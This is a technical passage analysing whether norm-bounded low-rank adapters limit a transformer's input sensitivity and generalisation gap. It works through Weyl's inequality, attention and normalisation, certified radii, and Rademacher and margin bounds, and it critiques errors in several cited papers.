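Limiting an adapter's spectral norm ensures that no singular value of the layer it modifies can change by more than that limit. The guarantee is much weaker for a deep network because the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply. In transformers, attention and normalisation weaken it further, so a useful guarantee requires limits on the inputs as well as the weights.

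### A single layer

Suppose ΔW has spectral norm at most δ. For any input v of length 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖W0v‖ − δ ≤ ‖(W0 + ΔW)v‖ ≤ ‖W0v‖ + δ.

Singular values depend only on lengths like these. Take any i-dimensional space of inputs and find the unit vector in it that W stretches least. The i-th singular value σi is the largest value this minimum reaches over all i-dimensional spaces. If no length changes by more than δ, then no minimum does either, and nor does the largest of them. Therefore

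|σi(W0 + ΔW) − σi(W0)| ≤ δ for every i,

which is Weyl's inequality for singular values. An update bound thus limits the sensitivity that fine-tuning adds to a layer, but leaves in place whatever sensitivity the layer already had.

The limit applies to the absolute change in stretch, so the relative change can be largest in the directions that W0 stretches least. With δ = 1, the stretch of an input direction that W0 scales by a factor of 8 can change by at most an eighth. If W0 scales a direction by 0.1, the adapted weight can scale it by up to 1.1, which is eleven times as much.

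The lowest spectral norm that W0 + ΔW can reach with a rank-r adapter is σr+1(W0). This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, because −ΔW has rank at most r, and no such matrix is closer to W0 than σr+1(W0) in spectral norm. The lower bound can be shown by counting dimensions. If the layer has k inputs, ΔW sends a space of at least k − r dimensions to zero, and the first r + 1 right singular vectors of W0 span a space of r + 1 dimensions. These dimensions add up to more than k, so the two spaces share a unit vector. ΔW has no effect on that vector, so W0 + ΔW stretches it as much as W0 does, by a factor of at least σr+1(W0).

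For example, let W0 have singular values 8, 5, 4 and 3, and let the adapter have rank 2. The floor is 4, the third singular value. Weyl's inequality and the floor together give the possible range of the new spectral norm:

| Update bound δ | Smallest possible norm | Largest possible norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 |

Increasing δ up to 4 lets the adapter remove more sensitivity. At δ = 4, an update that subtracts 4 from the first singular value and 1 from the second brings sensitivity down to its floor. Increasing δ further only raises the worst-case sensitivity.

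Rank also limits how many highly sensitive directions an adapter can create. On inputs that ΔW sends to zero, the layer behaves as before, so it stretches them by at most σ1(W0). The same dimension count then shows that at most r singular values of the new weight can exceed σ1(W0). A rank-8 adapter can create at most eight such directions, but without a norm limit each can be arbitrarily sensitive.

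### From one layer to twelve

A network of twelve linear layers, each with spectral norm 2, separated by activation functions with Lipschitz constant 1, has a Lipschitz bound of 2¹² = 4,096, the product of the layers' norms. If the adapter's update to each layer has spectral norm at most 0.1, each layer's norm rises to at most 2.1 and the bound rises to about 7,356. The network's bound therefore grows by about 80 per cent, although each layer's norm grows by at most 5 per cent.

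In general, the bound grows by at most the product of (1 + δ/σ1) over the adapted layers, where each layer has its own δ and σ1. Keeping the increase within 10 per cent would require limiting each of the twelve updates to about 0.016. Adapting fewer layers also limits the increase. With updates of 0.1 on only four layers, the bound rises to about 4,979.

These products can be far larger than the true constant, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the twelve layers alternate between diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), with a ReLU between consecutive layers. Every layer has norm 2, so the bound is 4,096, but every second layer undoes the stretching of the one before it, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the problem is NP-hard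 even for fully connected networks, so no efficient general method is known.

Because the bounds are loose, reducing one does not guarantee lower sensitivity. For example, two of the layers above, diag(2, 0.5) followed by diag(0.5, 2), have a product bound of 4 and a true constant of 1. Suppose an update of norm 0.2 changes the first layer to diag(1.8, 0.7). The product bound falls to 3.6, but the combined map becomes diag(0.9, 1.4), so the true constant rises to 1.4. Training with a penalty on the layers' norms would therefore favour an update that increases sensitivity.

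Proving that a constraint reduced sensitivity requires an upper bound on the constrained network's Lipschitz constant that is smaller than a lower bound on the unconstrained network's. The lower bound is easy to get, because the distance between any two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs can't exceed the true constant. The upper bound is difficult, because for a deep network it usually exceeds every measured ratio.

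### Adding a base constant and an update constant

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the product by adding one constant for the pretrained model to another for the update. Their paper, *Scaling Makes It Possible*, studies language models fine-tuned on systematically scrambled English. They write the fine-tuned model as the pretrained model plus a difference, gf = go + Δg. If go has constant Lo and Δg has constant Lg, then gf has a constant of at most Lo + Lg. Since Lo is fixed, they conclude that making Lg small directly improves stability.

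The inequality is correct, but Lg is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two whole networks, and a small weight update does not guarantee a small Lg. Suppose each of the twelve layers multiplies a number by 2, and fine-tuning changes each factor to 2.1. Each update has norm 0.1, but Lg is 2.1¹² − 2¹², or about 3,260.

With activation functions, Lg may not shrink at all as the update shrinks. Let the pretrained model be ReLU(x1) and the fine-tuned one ReLU(x1 + 0.01x2), a weight change of 0.01. At x1 = −0.005 and x2 = 1, the first ReLU is off and the second is on, so near this input the pretrained output stays at zero while the fine-tuned output changes at a rate of about 1. Lg is therefore about 1, and Lo + Lg is about 2. The fine-tuned model's true constant is 1.00005, and bounding its weight norm by 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 gives a much closer estimate.

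What a small update does guarantee is that the two models give similar outputs for the same input. For layers without biases, and activation functions that have constant 1 and send zero to zero, adding up the effect of changing one layer at a time gives

‖gf(x) − go(x)‖ ≤ [product of (σ1 + δ) − product of σ1] × ‖x‖.

In the ReLU example, the outputs differ by at most 0.01‖x‖. This supports using update bounds against forgetting, but two functions can have almost equal values everywhere and still have very different slopes.

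The sum Lo + Lg never falls below Lo, so the argument can't show that a fine-tuned model is less sensitive than the pretrained one. At best, it shows that fine-tuning didn't increase sensitivity by much.

Two supporting steps in the paper are wrong. One is a lemma that bounds a language model's Lipschitz constant by the product of its weight norms and activation constants, with the claim that residual connections don't increase it. A residual block that computes x + 0.5x has a constant of 1.5, but the lemma gives 0.5. For twelve such blocks, the true constant is about 130, while the lemma gives about 0.0002. Luo and colleagues' rule for residual blocks, which adds 1 to the constant of the wrapped part, gives the correct answer here.

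The other error is in a theorem that bounds the spectral norm after the method projects the weights towards their starting values with radius γ. The theorem wrongly assumes that a matrix's spectral norm is at most the square root of its rank times its infinity norm. A single column of 4,096 ones has rank 1 and an infinity norm of 1, whether that means the largest row sum or the largest entry, but its spectral norm is 64. The projected update can therefore be 64 times the theorem's bound. Jia and colleagues' algorithm still bounds each layer, because it finishes by clipping the singular values of the full weight.

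The constrained optimiser lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.11 on text in which part of each sentence was reversed. The model therefore learned the scrambled language better, but this result does not measure how much the output changes when someone alters the input. It also comes from full fine-tuning with several constraints at once, so it is only indirect evidence about bounded adapters.

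### Attention without a global constant

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant for any nonzero weights. A three-token example shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers x, t and −t, and let all the projection weights be 1. At x = 0, the first token attends equally to all three, so its output is their average, zero. If x increases slightly, attention shifts towards t and away from −t, and the first token's output changes at the rate (1 + 2t²)/3. With the same weights, this rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

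Bounding the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a serious restriction in practice, because a model has a finite number of possible inputs. Even when finite, the constant may be too large to be useful.

The available formulas also disagree widely. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, derived a local bound for image transformers. For N tokens stored as the rows of a matrix X, and perturbations up to size δ0, it is

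N(N + 1)(‖X‖ + δ0)² × (‖WV‖‖WQ‖‖WK‖ + ‖WV‖).

WQ, WK and WV are the query, key and value matrices. Their norms are spectral, and ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm. The query and key matrices determine how much each token attends to the others, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. With 100 tokens of length 1, weight norms of 1 and a very small perturbation, the formula gives about 2 million. A tighter formula by Castin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues reproduce, gives at most about 3,500 for the same layer, so most of the first figure comes from the method of proof.

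Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, removes the dependence on sequence length by measuring distance differently. The size of a change is the root-mean-square change in whichever token changes most. If no token has a root-mean-square size above B, the attention layer's constant is at most

‖WO‖ × the sum over heads of (‖WV‖ + cB²‖WQ‖‖WK‖‖WV‖),

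where WO is the output matrix and c is 2d/√dh for model width d and head width dh. For a width of 4,096 with 32 heads of width 128, c is about 724. Even if every norm and B equal 1, the bound is about 23,000. Converting it to ordinary Euclidean distance can add a further factor of up to the square root of the number of tokens.

If adapter updates raise the norms of all four matrices by 5 per cent, the term in the bound that contains all four rises by about 22 per cent. If the adapters cover only queries and values, that term rises by about 10 per cent. The other term contains only the value and output matrices, so bounding the query and key updates does not affect it.

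Emadi's local bound on the sensitivity of attention includes a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the attention can be split into two groups. A smaller factor gives a tighter bound. The factor is 0.36 if one token receives 90 per cent of the attention, and at least 0.97 if no token receives more than 17.4 per cent. In early training runs of three models with 774 million parameters, the average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the factor stayed close to 1 for at least half the sampled rows of every layer. For those rows, the local bound was hardly better than the worst case.

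Researchers have changed the architecture to avoid these problems. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists modified normalisation, reweighted residual branches and replacements for dot-product attention. An adapter can't make such changes by itself. For example, Kim and colleagues' attention replaces dot products with squared distances and requires the query and key matrices to be equal. Making two different pretrained matrices equal usually requires a high-rank update.

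### How normalisation can cancel or amplify a weight bound

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both include a small constant ε to avoid division by zero, then multiply by learned factors γ.

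If we ignore ε, doubling a token does not change its normalised value. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that multiplying the input by α divides the normaliser's rate of change by α. If a normaliser directly follows a linear layer without a bias, dividing that layer's weights by 10 therefore cuts the layer's spectral norm by 90 per cent without changing the combined function or the network's sensitivity.

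A smaller spectral norm can increase sensitivity. Suppose the normaliser scales every vector to length 1, and compare the weights diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 0.1) at the input (0, 1). The first weight maps the input to a vector of length 1 and stretches a small change along the first axis by 2, so the normalised output changes at rate 2. The second weight stretches the change only by 1 but maps the input to a vector of length 0.1. Normalisation then multiplies the change by 10, so halving the spectral norm makes the output five times as sensitive at this input.

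Depth can compound the effect. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its values across a batch of examples. The paper proves that, for any depth, there are orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their inputs, for which the network's Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth. Each of these matrices has norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1 at every depth.

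The construction uses two almost identical batches. The examples in the first are linearly dependent, so its matrix has less than full rank. The second differs by a tiny change that makes the rank full. Repeated rotation and normalisation spread out the second batch until its examples point in clearly different directions, while the first keeps its lower rank. The outputs end up a fixed distance apart even though the inputs were exponentially close. Soleymani and colleagues also attach a linear classifier to the network and show that the tiny change can flip a decision that had a substantial margin.

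The proof concerns the worst case. In the experiments, the specially constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but the ratios for random nearby pairs stayed almost flat even at the 95th percentile. The proof also requires examples to share batch statistics, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm treat each token separately. It does not show that language models behave this way, but it rules out any general theorem that derives a normalised network's sensitivity from its weight norms alone.

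### Local bounds that remain

Normalisation can also help, depending on where it comes. In a pre-norm transformer, each attention or feed-forward part receives normalised tokens, so its inputs are bounded however large the original ones were. If ε is above zero, LayerNorm itself has a constant of at most the largest γ (in absolute value) divided by √ε. Emadi combines these facts into a bound for a full layer:

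(1 + LN × LA)(1 + LN × LF),

where LN, LA and LF are the constants of the normaliser, the attention part on normalised inputs, and the feed-forward part. A pre-norm transformer can therefore have a finite global constant even though attention alone has none. The number is useless, however. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, a common setting, LN is about 316. Even if LA and LF were both 1, the bound would be about 100,000 for one layer and about 10⁶⁰ for twelve.

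LN is large because it covers tokens whose entries are almost equal, which the normaliser magnifies greatly. If every token's standard deviation is at least s, LN is at most the largest γ divided by s. With s = 1 and the other assumptions unchanged, the bound is 4 for one layer and about 17 million for twelve, which is still large but far below 10⁶⁰. The calculation depends on the smallest standard deviation of any token, so an average over tokens would not justify it. A token's length cannot replace its standard deviation either. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* gives the example of (100, 100, 100), which is long but has zero standard deviation.

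*ROAD* (2026) uses a similar condition for a transformer head that normalises its queries and keys. Its bound applies on a convex set of inputs where every query and key has at least a minimum length before normalisation. The set must be convex because the proof adds up the rate of change along the straight line between two inputs, so the minimum length must hold everywhere on that line.

A bounded adapter supports only a local guarantee about sensitivity. One can calculate a Lipschitz constant for a region of inputs from the norms of the final weights and limits on the size and spread of token vectors throughout that region. These limits have to come from the fine-tuned model, because even a small update changes the token vectors that later layers receive.

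### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

The certified radius introduced earlier follows from how far an attack can move a classifier's scores. Suppose the scores have constant L in Euclidean distance, and an attacker moves the input by a distance ρ. The vector of scores then moves by some vector u of length at most Lρ. The gap between the correct class and any other class changes by the difference between two entries of u. That difference is at most √2 times the length of u, with equality when the two entries are equal and opposite and the rest are zero. The gap can therefore shrink by at most √2Lρ, and the answer can't change as long as

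ρ < margin/(√2L).

With a margin of 2, L = 10 certifies a radius of 0.14, and L = 4,096 certifies about 0.0003. The bound of 7,356 for the same network after its updates certifies about 0.0002. The smallest possible change to one colour value in an 8-bit image, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.004, so the certificate for L = 4,096 covers no altered 8-bit image. The network may still be robust, but this calculation can't show it.

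A lower L does not enlarge the radius if the margin shrinks by the same factor. For example, dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 10 divides both L and the margin by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged.

A local constant can give a much larger radius, but the certificate can't extend beyond the region where that constant holds. If L = 10 applies only within 0.1 of the input, a margin of 2 certifies a radius of 0.1, even though the formula gives 0.14.

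For language models, the perturbation is usually a change to the vectors that represent the tokens. Replacing one token with another moves the vector by the distance between the two tokens' vectors. If that distance is 1 and L is 10, the margin must exceed about 14 to guarantee the same prediction. The certificate also covers only one next-token prediction, so guaranteeing a longer answer would require a sufficient margin at every step.

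### Low-rank weights and low-rank updates

Low rank might itself make a network easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that weights compressible by removing neurons or small singular values concentrate their strength in a few directions, which an attacker can exploit.

For a fixed Frobenius norm, lowering a matrix's rank raises its smallest possible spectral norm. A matrix with Frobenius norm 10 has a spectral norm of 1 if it has 100 equal nonzero singular values, 5 if it has four, and 10 if it has only one. In general, a matrix of rank r has a spectral norm of at least its Frobenius norm divided by √r.

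Barsbey and colleagues' main theorem gives an upper bound instead. For an h × h matrix, they take the k largest singular values and let ε be the share of the total that lies outside them. They let β be the relative drop from the largest of the k to the smallest. The spectral norm is then at most

(1 − ε)/(1 − β) × √h/k × the Frobenius norm.

The bound rises as k falls, but it can be very loose. If h is 400 and the matrix has ten equal nonzero singular values, the formula gives twice the Frobenius norm, while the true spectral norm is about 0.32 times the Frobenius norm. The simple lower bound above therefore supports their explanation better than the theorem does.

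Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on handwritten digits, using a nuclear-norm penalty to concentrate its singular values while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the strongest singular directions, as the explanation predicts. In a separate test with two-hidden-layer networks, the correlation between the robustness bound and the measured loss of robustness was 0.947. A loose bound can therefore rank similar networks well, although this doesn't make it a guarantee for any one of them.

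The pattern also appeared in larger image models and persisted under adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data. In one test, Barsbey and colleagues trained an image network with a penalty that concentrated its weights in fewer neurons, froze it, and trained only a new classifier on another dataset. Stronger concentration in the frozen network made the new classifier less robust. Adapters also build on a frozen base, so a weakness in that base can carry over to the new task.

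In these experiments, however, the full weight matrix is compressible, whereas in LoRA only the update is constrained to have low rank. The adapted weight W0 + ΔW usually keeps a high rank because W0 does. For example, adding a rank-8 matrix to a full-rank matrix of width 4,096 leaves a rank of at least 4,088. The study therefore gives no direct reason to expect an adapted model to be as fragile as a network whose full weight matrices have low rank.

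The update's Frobenius norm can also be concentrated in a few directions. Let W0 be the 100 × 100 identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1, and allow an update of Frobenius norm 1. If the update is spread evenly over all 100 directions, it raises the spectral norm to at most 1.1, but a rank-one update of the same size can raise it to 2. A low-rank adapter may therefore add more sensitivity than a full-rank change of equal Frobenius norm. Bounding the update's spectral norm by δ = 0.1 instead keeps the new spectral norm at or below 1.1, whatever the update's rank.

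## Theory: the argument that the constraint limits model complexity

Proponents of constrained adapters expect them to narrow the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. A model can lower its training loss by learning a real pattern or by memorising accidents of the sample, but only the pattern helps on new data. Proponents argue that limiting the update leaves fewer ways to memorise. Learning theory formalises this with upper bounds on the gap that are lower for smaller updates, but for networks of practical size these bounds are usually too large to be informative.

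### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit labels that carry no information. Take n inputs x1 to xn and give each a random sign εi, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Find the function f in the family whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the result over all draws of the signs:

complexity = average over ε of the largest value of (1/n) × the sum of εi f(xi).

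A family with only one function has complexity zero, because its outputs are fixed and their correlation with random signs averages to zero. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the family can match every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1. For a case in between, let the family be f(x) = wx with w between −c and c, and let 100 inputs all equal 1. The best w is c or −c, depending on which sign came up more often. The sum of 100 random signs has an average absolute value of about 8, so the complexity is about 8c/100, or 0.08c, and halving c halves it.

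Removing functions from a family can never raise its complexity, since the best fit within a smaller set is at most as good. This matters because of a standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − η, every function in the family satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)),

where the complexity is that of the family's losses. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04, so the complexity decides whether the limit is useful.

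Park and Lee (2026) show in *BQ-LoRA* that one output of a single linear layer has complexity at most ρR/√n when the weight has spectral norm at most ρ and the n inputs have length at most R. The weight acts on the sum of the inputs with random signs and can stretch it by a factor of at most ρ. The average length of that sum is at most R√n, far below the maximum of Rn, because the random signs make most of the inputs cancel.

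The same argument gives a bound for an adapter that does not depend on W0. The frozen part of the layer gives the same outputs whatever the update is, and these average to zero when multiplied by random signs. If the update has spectral norm at most δ, the complexity is therefore at most δR/√n. A token of width 4,096 whose entries have a root mean square of 1 has length 64. With 10,000 such inputs, the limit is 0.064 for δ = 0.1 and 0.64 for δ = 1. Rank makes no difference for a single output, because the update that best fits the random signs already has rank one.

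### The margin bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known result of this kind for deep networks. Take a classifier with weight matrices A1 to AL and, between them, activation functions that have Lipschitz constant 1 and send zero to zero. Choose a fixed reference matrix Mi for each layer. Then, with high probability, for every margin γ and every choice of weights,

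test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + a term of order ‖X‖S/(γn),

apart from constants, logarithms and a smaller term of order 1/√n. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, so ‖X‖/n equals R/√n if every input has length R. S is the spectral complexity:

S = (product of the spectral norms ‖Ai‖) × (sum over i of (bi/‖Ai‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where bi is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Ai − Mi. The first factor is the Lipschitz bound from the previous section, and the second measures how far the weights lie from the reference.

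The theorem divides S by the margin because margins alone depend on an arbitrary scale. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using unnormalised margins would be invalid. As with the certified radius, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases changes the margins and the product of the norms by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

### Measuring from the pretrained weights

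The reference matrices can be chosen freely, but they must be fixed before the sample is drawn. Bartlett and colleagues suggest identity matrices for residual networks and zero for AlexNet, an early image classifier. For an adapter, the natural choice is Mi = W0. The difference Ai − Mi is then the update ΔW, so S depends on the sizes of the updates and on the product of the norms of the full weights. Layers without an adapter add nothing to the sum, but their norms remain in the product.

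If only one layer has an adapter, that layer's own norm cancels, and S is the sum of the row lengths of its update, multiplied by the norms of all the other layers. Halving the update halves S, but bounding the layer's full weights changes S only if it also makes the update smaller.

The choice of reference can change S by orders of magnitude. Suppose a network has twelve layers of width 4,096, and each pretrained weight matrix is twice an orthogonal matrix, so its spectral norm is 2 and its row lengths sum to 8,192. The row lengths of a rank-8 update with spectral norm 0.1 sum to at most 18.1. S can then reach about 1.2 billion with zero as the reference, but at most about 2.6 million with the pretrained weights as the reference.

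Measuring complexity from the starting point avoids a problem with measures based on the whole weight, which can be very large even for an untrained network. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) considers a network with random weights and no training. It is a single function chosen without looking at the data, so its generalisation gap is of order 1/√n at any width. The product of its squared Frobenius norms nevertheless grows as a power of the width, while its distance from the starting point is zero.

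Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, derived a bound specifically for fine-tuning. They use the MARS norm, the largest absolute row sum. If both the pretrained and the final weight of layer j have norm at most Bj, and the distance between them is at most Dj, the main term is proportional to

(sum over j of Dj/Bj) × (product over j of 2Bj)/√n.

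The term does not depend directly on the number of weights. Halving every Dj halves it, and Gouk and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can control these distances, while the product depends mainly on pretraining. The product is also the larger problem, because its factors of 2 alone multiply the term by 4,096 for twelve layers. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) gives a related bound with factors of Bj + Dj in the product. A larger permitted distance enters that bound twice, once as capacity to fit the data and once through the product over layers.

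All these results require the pretrained weights to be independent of the fine-tuning examples, a condition that Gouk and colleagues state explicitly. If someone pretrained a model on the fine-tuning set until it had memorised every label, fine-tuning would need no update. The distance would then be zero and the theorem would imply almost no gap, even though the model might fail on new data. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if a public benchmark's training examples were in the pretraining text. Anyone applying the bound to a large language model has to check for this overlap, and can't do so from the weights alone.

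The theorems of Bartlett and colleagues and of Gouk and colleagues also assume ordinary layers with fixed activation functions. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so neither theorem covers a transformer without further restrictions on its inputs.

### How rank and norm work together

The Frobenius norm of a rank-r matrix is at most √r times its spectral norm, so a spectral cap of 0.1 allows a Frobenius norm of 0.28 at rank 8 and 0.8 at rank 64. Other measures of size grow with rank at different rates. For a square update of width 4,096 and spectral norm 0.1, the largest possible values are:

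| Measure of the update | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.28 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.8 | 6.4 | 409.6 |
| Sum of row lengths | 18.1 | 51.2 | 409.6 |

The margin bound depends on the row-length sum. At a fixed spectral cap, the limit on this sum is about 23 times lower for a rank-8 adapter than for a full-rank update in the same layer. Without a norm cap, low rank alone does not limit the sum.

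Real updates may fall short of these maxima, which require all the singular values to be equal. Park and Lee measured how evenly the singular values were spread in rank-16 adapters, using a ratio that is 16 when all the values are equal and 1 when only one value is nonzero. Ordinary adapters on two 7-billion-parameter models scored 8.1 and 8.4. Their nuclear norm was thus about 2.9 times their Frobenius norm, compared with a maximum of 4.

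The bounds can be applied without a cap, though a cap gives a limit that is known before training. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem holds for all weights at once, so one can train an ordinary adapter, measure its norms and insert them. Park and Lee say that their single-layer bound does not apply to ordinary LoRA without an external constraint, but the method they use for their own adapters, BQ-LoRA, would extend it to ordinary LoRA. BQ-LoRA stores only the signs of the entries of A and B and trains one scale s per layer. Since s has no fixed maximum, they apply the bound to a grid of possible maxima and pick the one that fits after training, which adds a logarithmic term to the bound. The same grid works for the measured norm of any adapter.

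### Bounds made for adapters

Several recent theorems apply directly to LoRA. They differ in whether the norm multiplies the bound or appears only in a logarithm, where tightening the norm constraint has little effect on the bound.

*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* analyses the generalisation gap when one adapter factor is random and frozen and the other is trained with entries no larger than M. For rank r and N examples, the gap is of order √(r/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses the network's sensitivity to its parameters, not to its inputs. M enters the bound only through a logarithm, so a tenfold cut in M helps much less than a tenfold cut in rank. For twelve hidden layers of width 4,096 at rank 8, the formula includes 425,984 trainable parameters. Even if its logarithmic factor were only 1, the bound would fall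 below 1 only after about 245 million examples.

The abstract describes a matching lower bound of order 1/√N, but the theorem guarantees only that some function in the family probably has a gap above 1/N. With 10,000 examples, 1/N is 0.0001, whereas 1/√N is 0.01. The lower bound also requires M to be large enough, so it doesn't apply to adapters with a tight cap.

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) bounds excess risk, which is how much worse the trained adapter performs than the best possible one. For weights of width d, the upper bound is of order rd/n, apart from a logarithm that contains the norm limit. This fast rate requires the ideal update to have rank at most r and the expected loss to grow quadratically with distance from it. Without the quadratic growth, the rate is √(rd/n), which is 0.1 when rd/n is 0.01. The constant in front includes the fourth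 power of the Lipschitz constant of the frozen function that follows the adapted weight, so the bound also depends on how sensitive that function is to its input.

The most useful result for norm constraints comes from Arunan J's theory of excess rank. If the ideal update has rank 8 and the adapter has rank 64, the theory predicts that minimising the training loss alone multiplies the excess risk by about eight. An estimator that penalises the nuclear norm and then truncates the rank avoids this increase, so a norm constraint can make up for a rank chosen too high. In 168 fine-tuning runs on small language models, validation loss was lowest at an intermediate rank in all three settings, and the increase at large ranks was statistically significant in two.

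Arunan J's lower bound contradicts this result as stated. It gives a minimum of order rd/n for every estimator in the rank-r class, even if the ideal update has a much lower rank r*, but another theorem in the same paper gives the nuclear-norm estimator a rate of r*d/n. Both can hold in general only if r* replaces r in the lower bound. The upper and lower bounds then match, apart from the logarithm, when the adapter's rank is exactly r*.

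In Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, the norm matters in full. They limit the nuclear norm of one update to D and keep the rest of the network frozen. Their bound on the complexity is

√2 × Lloss × Llater × D × (average spectral norm of EHᵀ)/N.

H contains the inputs to the adapted layer, one column per example, and E is a matrix of random signs. Lloss is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and Llater is the local Lipschitz constant of everything after the adapted layer, over the activations that permitted updates can produce. The loss and the inputs to the layer must be bounded. Rank does not appear because the limit on the nuclear norm already restricts the update's total size across all directions.

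The result depends on the directions of the inputs as well as their lengths. Suppose N inputs of length 64 enter a square layer of width 4,096. If they spread evenly over all directions, the spectral norm of EHᵀ is about 128√N. If they all lie along one line, it is about 4,096√N, because the random signs for all the outputs then act along the same input direction. With evenly spread inputs, both Lipschitz constants set to 1, and D = 0.8 (the most that a rank-8 update with a spectral cap of 0.1 allows), the complexity is at most about 1.4 with 10,000 examples and 0.14 with a million. The bound for a million examples is informative, but it depends on a favourable Llater, which a cap on the adapter does little to reduce.

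*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) gives an earlier guarantee that also uses Rademacher complexity, but for a linear approximation of the network around its pretrained weights. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues don't need this approximation. The bound in *BaRA* (2026) multiplies limits on the norms of the separate factors A and B. It can be loose because, as explained earlier, the product BA may be much smaller than the factor norms suggest.

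The table compares how the norm and input sensitivity enter the main results.

| Result | Rate | Effect of halving the norm limit | Input-Lipschitz constants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, measured from W0 | 1/√n | at least halves the main term | norms of all layers |
| Park and Lee, one linear layer | 1/√n | halves the bound | only the layer's own norm |
| *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* | √(r/N) | changes a logarithm | none |
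| Arunan J | rd/n | changes a logarithm | the function after the adapted weight |
| Nguyen-Chi and colleagues | 1/√N for inputs of bounded length | at least halves the complexity | the layers after the adapter |

For adapters, low complexity and low input sensitivity are separate properties. Bounding the update reduces the complexity of what fine-tuning can learn, even if the frozen model is very sensitive to its inputs. In most of these theorems, that sensitivity then multiplies the bound. In *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) combine LoRA with a transformer that is Lipschitz in its inputs and prove that the generalisation error of fine-tuning falls at least as fast as 1/√N. However, the Lipschitz property comes from clipping and normalisation layers in a small purpose-built model, so the result does not show what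 a cap on the adapter would achieve in an ordinary language model.

### Bounds far above one

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. In the twelve-layer example, S was at most 2.6 million. With inputs of length 64, a margin of 1 and 10,000 examples, the main term is about 1.7 million before constants and logarithms. Reducing it to 1 would take about 28 quadrillion examples. The bound can also be vacuous for a single layer. At the average scale that Park and Lee report for BQ-LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, a rank-16 update of width 4,096 with typical signs has a spectral norm of up to about 5. At a norm of 5, the complexity bound for 10,000 inputs of length 64 is 3.2. Park and Lee acknowledge that the values are not small for large models.

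The usual reply is that a bound can be numerically useless and still rank models correctly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins also correctly indicated that random labels were the harder task.

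This supports using the measure to compare whole networks on tasks of very different difficulty. Distinguishing two adapters trained on the same task is much harder. The experiments also give a reason to be cautious about penalties, because weight decay had little visible effect on the margins or on test error.

Park and Lee offer evidence closer to LoRA. On Qwen2.5-7B, the training loss of their binary adapters levelled off about 0.16 above that of ordinary adapters, but the binary adapters scored higher on the benchmark average. This result would be expected from a smaller family of functions. However, reducing each entry to its sign changes the directions an adapter can take as well as its size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm.

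### Poor predictions in large comparisons

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings to test whether over 40 complexity measures predict generalisation. Many norm-based measures, including spectral ones, predicted the generalisation gap poorly, and some were negatively correlated with it. Sharpness measures, which reflect how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, did better.

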